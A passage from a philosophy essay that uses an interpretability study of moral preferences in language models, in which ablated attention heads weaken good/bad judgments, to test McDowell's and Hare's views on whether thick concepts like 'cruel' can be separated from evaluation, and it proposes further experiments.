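Next, the researchers removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The models typically lost the following shares of their preference.

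| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| The same examples, then the phrase and "is" | 18% | 21% |
| Only the phrase and "is" | 24% | 22% |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| A question whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| A choice between the two versions, labelled A and B | 24% | 21% |

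Removing ten random attention heads usually caused a reduction of 1 to 7 per cent. On ETHICS, removing the located heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent.

When the prompt was only the phrase and "is", it did not call for a verdict, and the 28 evaluative words together received just 2 to 3 per cent of the probability. The models still leaned towards the positive words for the better version in at least 94 per cent of pairs. When choosing between A and B, the models picked the better version about 90 per cent of the time, although neither the question nor the answer contained a word like "good" or "wrong". The role of the heads was less clear in this test. Removing them did more damage than removing any random set in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for other norms, and in two models the preference grew. Some models may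 therefore use these heads largely to put an evaluation into words, and choose between acts in some other way.

The models also contained information about which standard applied. When completing "is a matter of", they favoured the raters' standard, such as morality or manners, for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. But removing the direction in a model's internal state that carries the moral category weakened moral preferences by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested this way.

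A general mechanism for good and bad, plus separate information about the kind of case, somewhat resembles Hare's account of thick words. But the researchers scored only thin answers, so it is not surprising that they found a mechanism for thin verdicts. Gabriel Abend raised much the same difficulty about brain imaging. The phrases also contain words like "mocking", which is thick or close to it, and the experiment doesn't show how a model gets from there to "bad". A better test of thick concepts would make the models choose among "cruel", "rude" and "unfair". All three are negative, so a model could not find the answer using only a general sense of good and bad.

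One part of the study does measure tracking, by comparing judgments of paired actions such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Across 23 such pairs, the models judged the version that endangered others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. The models therefore showed some sensitivity to a detail that matters, though less than one might hope.

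### Is a language model an outsider?

The disentangling argument relies on McDowell's premise that nobody could apply "cruel" correctly to new cases without understanding what people have against cruelty. If a language model can do this but doesn't care about cruelty, it seems that one can master the extension of *cruel*, everything to which the concept correctly applies, without the evaluation, and that the premise is false.

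One reply is that the model is not an outsider, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of what insiders write, including their complaints, apologies and excuses. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes human language as a primary medium of moral transmission, and reports that models trained on it come to separate moral categories much as people do. The title of *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) also fits this view. On this view, a model that applies "cruel" well has also learned what people have against cruelty.

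This reply seems right as far as it goes. McDowell required an outsider only to try to make sense of the community's attitude, not to share it. A model that cares about nothing could meet this requirement if it has learned, in whatever way a model can, why people object to cruelty and uses this to classify new cases. Its indifference therefore doesn't refute the premise. But we don't know whether the model needed what it learned about people's objections in order to succeed, so its success doesn't confirm the premise either.

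Even if a language model is nothing but arithmetic, its parameters need not amount to a non-evaluative formula for cruelty. The neurons of a person who uses the word well can also be described without mentioning cruelty, and nobody thinks that this refutes McDowell. Billions of numbers that happen to sort cases correctly also don't identify anything cruel acts have in common that would help the visitor.

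Researchers could learn more by inventing a community with an unfamiliar thick concept, giving the concept a made-up name, and showing a model a list of acts, each marked as falling under the concept or not. The list would contain no reasons and no sign of approval or disapproval, so the model would be in the visitor's position. Researchers might like to run the same experiment on children, but a model can go through it thousands of times. If the model sorted new cases well and could also say what the community cared about, McDowell could answer that it had worked out the point of the concept. If it sorted them well but neither its answers nor its internal states reflected that point, the result would cast doubt on his premise. The test requires a concept that the model could not just match to one it already had, and such a concept may be hard to invent.

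A purer test would be to train a model on text with every evaluation of cruelty removed, but this is probably impossible. The word "cruel" is easy to delete, but removing every "poor thing", every apology and every story with a villain as well would leave very little text to learn a language from.

The method of removing components looks more practical. Researchers could disable whatever a model uses to tell good from bad, and see whether it still sorts new acts into cruel and not cruel. They would need to remove much more than the ten heads, which account for only part of the preference. They would also need to let the model answer with neutral labels, because otherwise a failure might show only that it had lost its evaluative vocabulary. If the model could still pick out cruel acts, then it, at least, would be separating the description from the evaluation, as Hare supposed people could.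 If it could no longer pick out cruel acts but could still pick out painful ones, that would count against Hare but not establish inseparability. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, an act is cruel partly because it does something bad to the victim, so they would also expect a model that could no longer tell good from bad to lose track of cruelty.
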